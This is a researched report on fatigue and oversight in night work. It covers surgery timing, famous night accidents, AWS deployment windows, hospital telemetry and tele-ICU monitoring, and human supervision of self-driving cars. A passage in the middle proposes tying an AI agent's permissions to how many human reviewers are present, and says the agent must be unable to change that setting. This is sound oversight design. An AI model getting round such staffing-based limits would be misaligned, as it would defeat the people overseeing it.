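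Pooled studies link night surgery to more deaths than daytime surgery. *Patient outcomes related to the daytime versus after-hours surgery*, a 2019 meta-analysis, found that the odds of death were about a third lower by day. A 2020 analysis of 40 studies and nearly three million patients found that the unadjusted odds of death were 47% higher after hours. In the 18 studies that adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, the odds were 16% higher (confidence interval 6% to 28%).

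### Tired surgeons, sicker patients or fewer staff?

Patients who have surgery at night often need it urgently. *Does the time of day in orthopedic trauma surgery affect mortality* covered over 30,000 operations. Most night cases were emergencies, while about 60% of morning cases were planned and more experienced surgeons did most of them. *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors* found complications in 12% of gallbladder operations at night and 6.1% by day, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared similar patients. However, the matched patients also had similar hospital stays. If the researchers matched them on length of stay, they may have hidden some real harm, since complications keep people in hospital longer.

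Doctors can also make nights look safer than they are by postponing the hardest cases until morning. Boutera, Dybvik and colleagues (2026), in *After-hours hip fracture surgery*, studied 98,607 Norwegian patients. Surgeons reported complications in 2.9% of daytime, evening and night operations alike, although a larger share of the night surgeons were inexperienced. Night patients were slightly less likely to die within 30 days, probably because they were healthier before surgery. But the study defined night as starting at 10 p.m., and 65% of the night operations took place before midnight, so it provides little evidence about surgery at 4 a.m.

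Operations that could have waited are the most relevant to scheduling. *Effect of time of day on outcomes in elective surgery* (Meewisse, Gribnau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed only those. Three studies with 611,230 patients found more deaths after evening or night surgery, and three with 142,355 found no difference. Most of the studies were retrospective, and some didn't correct for differences between patients.

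Researchers have also tried to isolate the effect of fatigue by studying surgeons the day after they operate at night. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of nearly 500,000 daytime operations, 13,000 of them by surgeons who had operated the night before. After adjustment, 5.9% of patients in each group died or had a major complication. An earlier Ontario study of 38,978 patients, reported in PBS's *Surgeons' late-night work doesn't cause patients harm, study says*, also found no difference. These results suggest that losing one night's sleep does not have a large effect on surgery, but the surgeons were working by day, with a team around them, and some who felt exhausted may have postponed operations.

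Staffing may matter even when nobody works at night. OR Manager (2025) describes another Ontario study, of 429,691 patients, in which those who had surgery just before a weekend had about 5% higher odds of death, a complication or readmission than those who had it just after. The first days of recovery after a Friday operation fall at the weekend, when hospitals often have fewer staff.

Night surgery probably carries some extra risk, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from fatigue. Employers don't need that figure to schedule planned work for daytime, when more staff are available and they are more alert, but they would need it to decide whether to spend money on longer rest or a bigger night team. Andrea Cortegiani, an Italian researcher quoted in NL Times' *Night-time surgeries have higher risk of complications, longer hospital stays* (2019), suggests that hospitals should perhaps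 operate outside daytime hours only where that is normal practice and the teams are prepared for it.

### Three famous accidents at night

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident began at about 4 a.m., the Bhopal gas leak at about 12.40 a.m. and the Chernobyl explosion at 1.23 a.m. People often cite the three together as proof that tired workers cause disasters. *Sleep debt and industrial accidents* (Cook, 2010) quotes a popular book that adds the Exxon Valdez oil spill and claims that "every one of the great industrial disasters" of the previous twenty years happened in the middle of the night.

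A more careful source for the idea is a 1988 report by a committee of sleep researchers, whose chairman, Merrill Mitler, said they "did not want to cry wolf". The committee concluded that a disproportionate number of destructive errors happen in the two periods of the day when the brain tends towards sleep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Make the World Safer; Take a Nap*.

People cite these three accidents together partly because they happened at night, which weakens them as evidence that night operations are riskier. Their timing would be fairly strong evidence if somebody had picked them before looking up the times, since the chance of three randomly timed accidents all falling within the same eight night hours is (⅓)³, or about 4%. Two of them also happened before 2 a.m., earlier than the usual circadian low.

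Even a full list of accidents can't show which hours are riskiest without a count of the work done in each hour. In *Adverse event severity in weekend and after-hours interventional radiology*, 84% of adverse events happened during weekday working hours. Hospitals presumably do most of their procedures then, so this doesn't mean those hours are more dangerous.

Each disaster had other causes too. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, which could have misled even a rested operator. At Bhopal, several safety systems were out of service. Fatigue may have made both accidents worse, but we can't tell from the time of day whether it did.

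Chernobyl is the most useful of the three for scheduling. The explosion happened during a safety test that the plant had planned to run in the daytime. A grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying power, which delayed the test by hours, so the night shift ran it. Whether or not those operators were tired, they had taken over a risky procedure that another shift had expected to carry out. A plant can prevent this by deciding beforehand that a test that misses its slot will wait for the next suitable day.

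### Morning or afternoon?

The afternoon dip is a weak reason to avoid afternoons. Apart from Wright's study, the surgical evidence mostly shows no difference between morning and afternoon. Meewisse and colleagues found none in four small studies, and *Daytime and outcomes after cardiac surgery* (Fudulu, Dimagli and colleagues, 2021) found none in 91,248 British heart operations. Cochrane's *Does the time of day when heart surgery is performed* found only one randomised trial, with 88 patients, which suggested less damage to the heart muscle in the afternoon.

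A patient's own body clock might explain a result like that. Warman, de Souza and colleagues (2026) report in *The implications of circadian rhythms for anaesthesia* that the time of day changes the effects of many anaesthetic drugs. Some local anaesthetics last two to three times longer at about 3 p.m. than in the morning, according to the University of Auckland's *Body clock may speed surgical recovery* (2026). This doesn't explain Wright's result, because longer-lasting pain relief should, if anything, reduce pain problems in the afternoon. But it is another reason not to treat surgical outcomes as a measure of how alert the staff were.

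More practically, a morning start leaves time for repairs. If faults usually appear within three hours, a repair takes an hour and the team goes home at 5 p.m., the latest sensible start is 1 p.m. On a Friday it may be better to wait until Monday, because a slower fault could surface when nobody is at work.

Very early starts don't suit everyone. An evening type who naturally sleeps from 2 to 10 a.m. would reach the low point of her body clock about three hours later than someone who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., so she would be least alert during a risky restart at 7 a.m. A morning type would have more trouble late in the evening. Late morning is a reasonable compromise for a mixed team.

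### What waiting costs

Doctors have directly tested whether delaying surgery for appendicitis makes the appendix more likely to burst. BJS Academy's *Role of preoperative in-hospital delay on appendiceal perforation while awaiting appendicectomy (PERFECT)* (2024) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 1,822 patients with uncomplicated appendicitis to surgery within 8 hours or within 24. The appendix burst in 8% of the first group and 9% of the second.

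The trial somewhat understates the effect of waiting, because 24% of the patients in the 24-hour group had surgery within eight hours. When the researchers left those patients out, the difference was 3.1 percentage points, with an interval of −0.2 to 6.4 (Mohindra and McLeod, 2023). That interval extends past the 5-point increase the trial had set as acceptable. *The impact of timing on outcomes in appendicectomy*, which pooled many studies, found that longer delays worsened outcomes but the time of day did not affect complications. It still concludes that uncomplicated cases can safely wait until morning if the total time in hospital stays under 24 hours.

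Some night work can move without delaying anything urgent. Patient Safety Solutions' *Night-Time Surgery* (2020) notes that many after-hours operations are planned cases that were scheduled late or delayed. Better daytime planning could reduce their number. In Norway, the share of hip fracture operations done at night fell from 22% in 2005 to 7.1% in 2023. Boutera and colleagues suggest that reserving operating rooms for emergencies during the day may have helped hospitals do this without making patients wait longer.

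Other work is safer at night because fewer people are in the way. Railways repair track when trains aren't running. Some software teams release changes at night for a similar reason. A start-up described on AWS's community site did this to avoid disrupting its daytime users, but found that it wasn't foolproof.

The choice depends on how many people a fault affects and for how long. Suppose a service has 3,000 users by day and 600 at night. If a bad release takes 10 minutes to undo by day, it causes 30,000 user-minutes of disruption. If the on-call engineer needs 40 minutes to undo it at night, the total is 24,000, so night is slightly better. If she needs an hour, the total is 36,000, so daytime is better.

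### Fewer people, fewer permissions

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, prevents automatic software releases from starting at night, at weekends and on holidays, because on-call engineers take longer to respond then. Many teams also rule out Fridays and late afternoons. In an article that AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST, engineer Clare Liguori explains that nobody actively watches most releases. The release software checks for problems and reverses a bad release by itself, but sometimes a person has to finish the repair.

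AWS avoids making the permitted hours too short, because changes would then pile up and go out together, and any one of them could cause trouble. The software also blocks releases at any hour while a serious alarm is active. Developers can override the block to release a fix for a serious problem.

An employer could apply the same idea to any automated system, including an AI agent, by restricting what it may do when fewer people are available to oversee it.

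| Who is available | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Two rested reviewers at their desks | All its usual tasks, with both approving irreversible steps |
| One reviewer at her desk | Reversible tasks only |
| One reviewer on call, possibly asleep | Read data, run tests and prepare changes for the morning |
| Nobody has answered the evening test page | Bring current work to a safe stop and start nothing new |

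These permissions are better tied to who is present than to the time of day. A rule based on hours would allow everything at noon even if both reviewers were off sick. The US rule on holding aircraft on runways already depends on who is present. The system must not be able to change the setting, and a manager shouldn't be able to sign in a reviewer who has gone home.

Narrowing an agent's permissions halfway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving a database at 10 p.m. when the last reviewer leaves, stopping might leave half the records in each place. The system should therefore check, before a task starts, that there is time to finish it and, if necessary, reverse it while enough people are still there.

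Urgent work needs an exception, and AWS gives its exceptions more oversight than ordinary releases. To speed up a security fix, for example, a team must get its most experienced engineers to review the change, keep it as small as possible and watch the release as it happens. An employer could require the same at 3 a.m., even if that means waking two people. If urgent night work comes up every week, the employer needs a night team.

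Holding requests overnight also creates a morning queue. If 24 requests are waiting at 9 a.m. and each takes four minutes, one reviewer won't finish until 10.36. A second reviewer for the first hour would clear the queue by 9.48. The system should sort the requests by urgency and drop any that no longer matter.

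## What has overnight patient monitoring shown?

People monitoring hospital patients from another room or building can spot many whose condition is getting worse. Hospitals have not clearly shown that this reduces deaths, partly because someone at the bedside still has to act in time.

Two services monitor patients day and night. In *central telemetry*, patients on ordinary wards wear small transmitters, and technicians in one room watch the heart rhythms of dozens of them at once. *Tele-ICU* supports intensive-care units remotely, often at night, like the service that Emory ran partly from Australia. A telemetry technician who sees an emergency phones the ward, while a tele-ICU doctor can also advise on treatment.

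*What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) cites a national survey in which 61% of respondents worked at US hospitals with dedicated telemetry watchers. Of those respondents, 62% said the watchers sat away from the patients' unit, though only 6% said they were in a separate building. In hospitals without dedicated watchers, nurses may have to check the monitors between other tasks.

### Cleveland's monitoring room

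In 2016, Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published results from an off-site room that watches patients at four Cleveland Clinic hospitals. Each technician there watched up to 48 patients, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* gives these figures for the first 13 months:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients monitored | 99,048 |
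| Notifications to ward staff | 410,534 |
| Patients for whom staff called the emergency team | 3,243 |
| Those whose heart rhythm or rate had changed in the hour before | 979 |
| Changes that technicians detected and correctly reported | 772 (79%) |
| Patients about whom technicians warned the emergency team directly | 105 |
| Those who then had a cardiac arrest | 27 |
| Those whom the team resuscitated | 25 |

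So the technicians failed to detect or correctly report about a fifth of the changes that came before an emergency call.

Cantillon compares the 93% of patients who were resuscitated after a direct warning with a national survival rate of about 24% for cardiac arrests in hospital. That comparison is too generous, because *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* describes the 93% as the share whose circulation returned, and some of those patients could have died later. The figure also comes from only 27 patients.

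Monitored patients had 122 arrests during the study and 126 in the 13 months before it, a difference that could easily be chance. The hospitals had also tightened their criteria for telemetry, which cut the number of low-risk patients monitored each week by 15.5%. Because both changes came together and hospitals weren't randomly assigned to the old or new system, the study can't isolate the effect of the off-site room. It does suggest that the hospitals could monitor fewer patients without a large increase in arrests.

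### How many patients can one technician watch?

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015). In it, 42 technicians and nurses each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 simulated patients for four hours, while writing up events and making phone calls as they would at work. At some point one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood.

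The more patients people watched, the longer they took to report a problem. People watching 48 patients missed a 20-second target significantly more often than any other group.

Technicians in Cleveland also watched up to 48 patients each. The two results are compatible, since Cleveland's 79% might have been higher if each technician had watched fewer patients.

Segall's experiment has encouraged a limit of 40 patients per technician. In the Joint Commission's *Case Example #1*, a teaching case from the organisation that accredits US hospitals, two technicians share 120 patients. After a death, the hospital adds a third technician so that each has 40, citing the experiment. But the experiment didn't show that 40 is safe. It tested only eight or nine people at each patient load, so it could easily have missed a real difference between 32 and 40. An employer should treat 40 as a ceiling and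 choose a lower number for a long night shift.

The limit also has to hold during breaks. In the Joint Commission's case, one technician was away fetching a used monitor, which left her colleague with all 120 patients. With three technicians on duty, a break leaves the other two with 60 patients each. Keeping each technician at 40 during breaks takes four on duty, which requires 21 employees around the clock instead of 15.75.

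When software screens patients, the number assigned to each person can be a poor measure of workload. In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, Cantillon explains how about a dozen people came to monitor more than a thousand patients, or over 80 each. An algorithm shows them only the few patients who may need attention. This changes the job from watching a display to working through an alert queue, so the employer should limit alerts per hour rather than patients per person. Somebody should also check a sample of the patients the algorithm leaves out, to find out how often it misses one who needs attention.

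### Thousands of alarms, few emergencies

*Alarm fatigue* occurs when people become less sensitive to alarms after hearing too many false or unimportant ones. Cleveland Clinic says that fewer than 10% of telemetry alerts matter immediately.

Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms*, counted 20,775 alerts in two months at a 545-bed hospital. Two watchers were always on duty, so each dealt with about seven alerts an hour. They intercepted 87% as false or unimportant, which left the nurses with about 44 a day instead of 340. Together the two watchers cost $800 a day, or about $2.70 for each alert they intercepted.

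None of the alerts for the deadliest rhythms led to a call for the resuscitation team. The watchers were clearly useful to the nurses, but after two months of such alerts without a call, a watcher could become reluctant to report the next one. The study can't show how quickly these watchers would have recognised a real arrest.

The simplest way for hospitals to reduce alarms is to monitor fewer of the patients who don't need it. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients admitted with chest pain, in which monitoring produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour but changed treatment for only 0.2% of the patients.

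Cardiovascular Business describes a health system that changed its ordering protocol and started telemetry 43% less often, with no increase in deaths, cardiac arrests or emergency team calls. If the number of patients monitored at any time fell by the same proportion, a technician with 48 patients would have about 27. But the researchers compared only about a month before the change with a month after it, so they could have missed a small increase in harm. A 2026 study, *Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association Guidelines*, also found that ordering prompts significantly reduced monitoring without worse outcomes. Even then, at least 17.7% of initial orders fell outside the guidelines.

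Fixing loose wires can also reduce false alarms. About 42% of the Cleveland room's notifications came from problems such as failed leads, which raise a false alarm and hide the patient's heart rhythm. In the Joint Commission's case, one patient's leads had come off so often that staff assumed it had happened again, when in fact the patient was dying. A faulty sensor in a plant causes the same two problems, so the plant should repair it before asking operators to be more patient with the alarm.

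### A technician on hold

Sandau and Funk describe a 78-year-old woman with a serious infection whose heart began to slow. A technician in another part of the hospital noticed and phoned her ward several minutes before anyone found her. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the ward put the technician on hold. While he waited, he watched her heart stop. When he called back, nobody answered, and he wondered whether staff were already with her or the reading was wrong. By then the nurse had found her without a pulse, and the team couldn't revive her.

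A more alert technician would have made little difference, because this one had seen the problem but had no other way to reach someone who could act. Sandau and Funk recommend a written procedure that names a backup, such as the emergency team, for when the nurse doesn't answer.

The hospital that Palchaudhuri and colleagues studied had automated much of this. If the watcher didn't intercept an alert in time, the system texted the patient's nurse, then the nurse in charge of the ward, then the nurse in charge of the monitoring room. If every step had the same time limit, the messages would go out as follows when nobody responded:

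| Alert | Patient's nurse | Ward's charge nurse | Monitoring room's charge nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected deadly rhythm | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Extremely fast or slow heart | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 1½ minutes |
| Loose lead or low battery | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

This arrangement works well with tired technicians, because one who falls asleep delays a message by 15 seconds instead of blocking it. It doesn't protect against a technician who dismisses a real alert out of habit.

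An extra person between the watcher and the nurse can speed up the response. *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (2022) timed simulated emergencies and found faster responses when an intermediary passed on the alert than when watchers contacted nurses directly. This is probably because the intermediary can answer the phone while the nurse is with another patient. Hospitals weren't randomly assigned to these systems, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

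A quick phone call is only the first part of the response. PBS reported on a study of 6,789 hospital cardiac arrests in which staff gave the electric shock later than the recommended two minutes in 30% of cases. Of the patients shocked within two minutes, 39% survived, compared with 22% of those shocked later.

As a rough calculation, if technicians report 79% of dangerous rhythms and staff respond in time to 70% of the reports, 55 patients in 100 get timely treatment. Raising detection to 84%, as Cleveland later did, would add 3.5 patients per 100, and raising timely response to 75% would add 4. The two rates come from different patients and hospitals, but the calculation shows why an employer shouldn't spend the whole budget on improving detection.

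A 2026 review, *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cites an analysis of incident reports in which nearly all the events that caused severe harm or death involved a human or procedural failure rather than a fault in the monitoring equipment. A chemical plant could test its own procedures by raising a practice alarm at 4 a.m. and having the first person on the contact list not answer.

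### Does remote intensive care save lives?

The favourable evidence for tele-ICU comes mainly from comparisons of patients before and after a hospital introduced it. *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care* reviews a 2011 study by Craig Lilly and colleagues, in which staff followed guidelines for preventing blood clots, stomach ulcers and pneumonia more often once they had remote support. Patients had fewer cases of pneumonia from ventilators and fewer bloodstream infections from catheters, but no fewer kidney injuries. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* reports that what appears to be the same study also found lower odds of death and shorter hospital stays.

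Much of that improvement may have little to do with overnight monitoring, since a remote nurse can also notice during the day that a patient hasn't had a drug to prevent clots. A later analysis by Lilly's team is more relevant to overnight work, linking lower mortality, shorter stays or both to several practices, including faster responses to alerts and a specialist's review within an hour of admission.

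Other hospitals have reported similar gains. *Telemedicine in Intensive Care Units*, a 2021 review, found significantly lower mortality in 13 of the 19 studies that reported it. But hospitals that introduce tele-ICU often change other practices at the same time, and the choice of outcome can flatter the results. *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* gives these figures for one community hospital:

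| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 630 | 2,193 |
| Died in intensive care | 50 (7.9%) | 84 (3.8%) |
| Died later in the same hospital stay | 6 (1.0%) | 69 (3.1%) |

Deaths in intensive care fell by half, but deaths after patients left it tripled as a share of admissions. (The last row is all hospital deaths minus intensive-care deaths.) The overall fall in hospital deaths was not statistically significant. Patients left intensive care sooner after the change, so some deaths may have happened on another ward instead.

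Randomised trials have been less encouraging. The TELESCOPE trial involved 30 intensive-care units in Brazil. Its design paper, *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial*, describes daily rounds led by a remote specialist, who discussed patients with the local team. According to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, the rounds did not shorten stays in intensive care or improve the measured care processes. The intervention in ERIC, a Berlin trial, led staff to meet more of the trial's standards for good care, but the trial did not show a direct improvement in patients' outcomes.

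TELESCOPE's 2024 result is a good reason to doubt that remote expertise helps wherever a hospital adds it. It is much weaker evidence about night cover, because the trial tested scheduled daytime rounds rather than monitoring by someone who responds when a patient deteriorates overnight.

Newer studies haven't settled the matter. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (2026) followed 26,684 patients in Japan and found that tele-ICU was associated with fewer deaths and complications and lower costs. It accounted for trends that predated tele-ICU, which makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it wasn't randomised.

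The Brazilian study of COVID-19 patients, also from 2026, linked lower mortality to the share of days on which a remote specialist discussed the patient. Patients who died within hours of arriving might never have been discussed, which could make the discussions look more protective than they were. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, the protocol for a second TELESCOPE trial, still describes the effect of tele-ICU on patients' outcomes as uncertain. That trial combines remote rounds with other support and was planned to run in 25 units until January 2026.

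### Does the specialist need to be there at night?

In 2013, Meeta Kerlin and colleagues published a randomised trial, run at one American hospital, that compared having intensive-care specialists on site at night with having them available by phone. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes what appears to be this trial as finding no significant effect on length of stay or deaths in intensive care.

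Observational studies fit that result. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no association between night staffing patterns and hospital deaths, after adjusting for risk. In the most common pattern, a trainee doctor covered only that unit at night, with a specialist on call only for the same unit. *Off hour admission to an intensivist-led ICU* found no higher mortality among patients admitted off-hours to three Dutch units, where specialists were on call but came in to see every unstable patient.

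These findings don't show that a worker on call by phone can replace the night shift. Intensive-care patients have nurses nearby, and in these Dutch and English units junior doctors often provided cover too, so someone could notice a problem and begin treatment while the specialist was on her way. The review that describes the American trial also cites evidence that round-the-clock specialists reduce deaths in units where other doctors direct the care, but not where specialists already direct it.

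A plant could follow the same model by keeping a competent operator awake while the engineer who designed the process sleeps. The operator needs permission to stop the process without waiting for the engineer to answer. If the only person awake is allowed only to make a phone call, the plant has copied the weakest part of telemetry without the bedside team.

### How tired were the watchers?

Few of these studies measured the watchers' fatigue. Everyone in Segall and colleagues' experiment worked for four hours, so comparing the groups shows the effect of more patients but not of a longer shift. Cleveland's 79% combines all hours of the day. The planned measures for Emory's pilot covered sleepiness but not missed problems.

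Shift length may also matter. A Polish pilot study, *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, found more alarm fatigue among nurses who worked 12-hour shifts. Bedside nurses, however, do a different job from remote technicians. Telemetry technicians at Carilion Clinic in Virginia also work 12-hour shifts, and researchers at Virginia Tech Carilion have worked with them to build a simulator that records time on task and errors.

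Hospitals could use records they already keep to check whether technicians miss more events in the early morning. If Cleveland's 979 events were spread evenly over the day, about 160 happened between 2 and 6 a.m. That would be enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 21% to 31% in those hours, but not a rise of two or three points. To find smaller effects, a hospital could add practice emergencies to the technicians' screens, as airports add pictures of weapons to screeners' displays, and stop each test before staff were sent to a patient who didn't need help.

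## What has supervising automated vehicles shown?

People who monitor a self-driving car from inside it can stop paying attention within half an hour, even when they know a camera is filming them. Companies have published much less about the people who help these cars from an office, and little about their working hours.

Overseeing automated vehicles involves three jobs. A *test operator* sits in the driver's seat while the software drives, and must take over within seconds if it fails. California's Department of Motor Vehicles expects the operator to monitor the road, the vehicle and the software all at once, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules. A *remote assistant* answers requests from vehicles whose software can't determine how to proceed, but doesn't steer. A *remote driver* steers and brakes over a data link.

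The test operator's job is closest to watching a radar screen, and the assistant's is closest to working through an alert queue. A remote driver is busy the whole time, so her fatigue is probably much like any other driver's.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driven by software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the test operator had started her shift at 7.30 p.m. and had been driving or supervising for about 45 minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control.

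She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but doesn't classify her as one |
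| 3.9 | The vehicle leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second pause so that the vehicle wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and the operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real. But the alert came far too late to help, so the operator had to notice the pedestrian herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

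In the four-hour experiment with simulated vehicles, one man did well enough by glancing every minute and a half, but in the Tempe crash the operator looked away for five seconds, which was too long.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the crash, even though it happened at night. The operator had got home from her previous shift at 3.15 a.m., had about seven hours in which she could sleep, and then travelled to Tucson and back, over 100 miles each way, before work. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, though the interviews, phone records and witness accounts they relied on can't show exactly how long she slept. Her phone use is enough to explain why she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

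### What Uber had removed

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made logging simpler by installing a tablet, and it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more vehicles.

The NTSB concluded that this change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard, because a second person could have spotted the hazard or reminded the operator of her responsibilities. Investigators couldn't establish that a second person would have prevented the crash, and someone looking at a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian. But the operator probably would not have streamed a television show for the whole trip with a colleague beside her.

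Checking camera recordings more often might also have stopped her. One camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. Supervisors checked so few recordings that you can't tell from that number how common phone use was. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a reward for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

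Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real car might have done worse, but automatic braking doesn't depend on a person paying attention.

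When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left the Volvo's braking on. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two hours, instead of four and a half as before the crash. The new limits were sensible but wouldn't have affected an operator who was 45 minutes into her drive. Uber also made two changes that would have had more effect, putting a second person back in the vehicle and installing a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

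### Google's employees at the wheel

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had seen similar behaviour years earlier. The company's 2022 paper *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, describes tests in 2012 and 2013 of a car that could drive itself within a motorway lane but needed constant supervision. The drivers were Google employees who hadn't worked on the system. They had two hours of training and knew Google was monitoring them.

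Videos showed drivers using personal devices and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods, and some fell asleep. By the end of the programme, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point. Google found incautious behaviour in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of sessions longer than 30.

A longer session gives a driver more chances to misbehave. But if the risk per minute were constant and a typical short session lasted ten minutes, a long session would have to last about an hour and a half to reach 66%. Unless the long sessions were that long, drivers probably became less careful as they went on.

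We can't use the percentages to set a limit on watches, because they combine phone use with drowsiness and the paper doesn't give the number of drivers or sessions. They also come from a company that used the tests to justify building cars that don't rely on a driver. Even so, the case of a driver asleep on a motorway is hard to dismiss.

### Waymo's fatigue framework

Waymo still uses test operators while it develops its software, and a 2022 framework by Favaro and colleagues recommends twenty measures to keep them alert. The framework is a proposal for the whole industry, so it doesn't show how consistently Waymo or its contractors follow each measure.

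The first step is to teach new operators what causes fatigue and how to recognise it. They work in pairs before they supervise a car alone. If an operator often becomes drowsy, her employer should reassess her before letting her work alone.

The framework recommends keeping start times stable. If a shift has to start four hours later, the employer should spread the change over two days, and before moving anyone to an earlier start, allow extended time off. The framework gives no maximum length for a watch or a shift, so employers have to set those limits themselves.

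When operators start or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale. Anyone who reports 6 or more should consider an extra break and then rate their sleepiness again. Managers shouldn't use these ratings to judge performance, because that would give operators a reason to claim they were alert. Employers should also expect to need a lot of relief at night under this rule, since two of the three groups of plant operators in the earlier sleepiness studies averaged more than 6 by the end of a night shift.

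Operators can take an extra break whenever they choose. A supervisor or the monitoring system can also offer one, which helps operators who haven't noticed they are getting drowsy.

In the car, a camera tracks the operator's eyes and head. If the system detects fatigue or distraction, it may sound a tone, shake the seat or flash a light. It also sends the video to several remote raters, who independently score the operator's fatigue on a five-level scale. At the fourth level, for example, the operator's eyelids may stay closed for two seconds or longer. The raters also check every operator periodically, and they don't know which videos the system has flagged, so a flag can't influence their ratings. If one rater sees severe fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor should act at once, without waiting for the other raters.

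The raters are also doing a monitoring job, some of it presumably at night. Their employer has to limit their watches too, or fatigue will become a problem in the office instead of the car.

Waymo also gives operators small tasks to keep them engaged. If an operator has had little to do for a certain time or distance, the car might play a spoken question about the driving conditions, which she answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The timing varies so that she can't predict the next question, and she can ignore a question when she needs to concentrate on the road. If she misses one, the system may play another. After a second miss, it may sound an alert, start a video check or connect her to support staff.

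Asking the operator spoken questions about the road is a better test than a button that only shows whether she is awake, because she has to know what is happening to answer correctly. Speech also avoids a problem with Uber's tablet, which required the operator to look away from the road. But Favaro and colleagues cite research in which the benefits of such tasks were short-lived, so questions can't replace breaks.

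When an operator becomes drowsy, a supervisor contacts her and may suggest a break with exercise or conversation. In serious cases, the company can send people to collect her and the car. Her employer can also give her work off the road for the rest of the shift. If the drowsiness keeps recurring and support doesn't help, she may lose permission to operate the vehicles. That is reasonable for safety, but it gives operators a reason to hide their fatigue, even if managers promise not to punish honest reports.

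Favaro and colleagues don't report whether drowsiness, missed hazards or crashes fell after Waymo introduced these measures. They acknowledge that much of the research on the individual techniques involves tasks other than supervising advanced automation. Waymo could test some of the measures fairly easily, for example by randomly choosing which shifts include questions from the car and having raters score the videos without knowing which shifts those were.

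### Would a colleague notice?

The NTSB saw the second operator as a useful safeguard, but Waymo found that a second operator often fails to detect the driver's fatigue. The second operator sits beside the driver, facing forward, and can't see the driver's face clearly. They may also have other work to do, and they get tired too.

Social pressure made the problem worse. Waymo found in discussions with operators that some were proud of not looking tired in front of a colleague, and that people were reluctant to report somebody they liked. They tended to take extra breaks when the other person needed one. Operators also assumed that everything was fine until their colleague said otherwise, much like the social loafing in experiments with pairs. The paper gives no numbers on this, so it can't show how often a colleague failed to speak up.

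The two accounts are compatible. A passenger can easily notice a driver watching television, and she may also see a pedestrian the driver has missed. She is much less likely to notice the driver's eyes closing a little more slowly than an hour ago. A company that pays for a second person should therefore give her a clear duty to watch the road and rely mainly on a camera to detect drowsiness.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

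Driverless taxis have no test operator but still rely on people. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the resulting report from his office, shows that all seven use such staff and refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

Waymo reportedly has about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. The assistants mainly respond to requests for help from vehicles, so it would be misleading to compare their workload with that of telemetry technicians, some of whom watch a similar number of patients (48) but have to notice problems on every screen.

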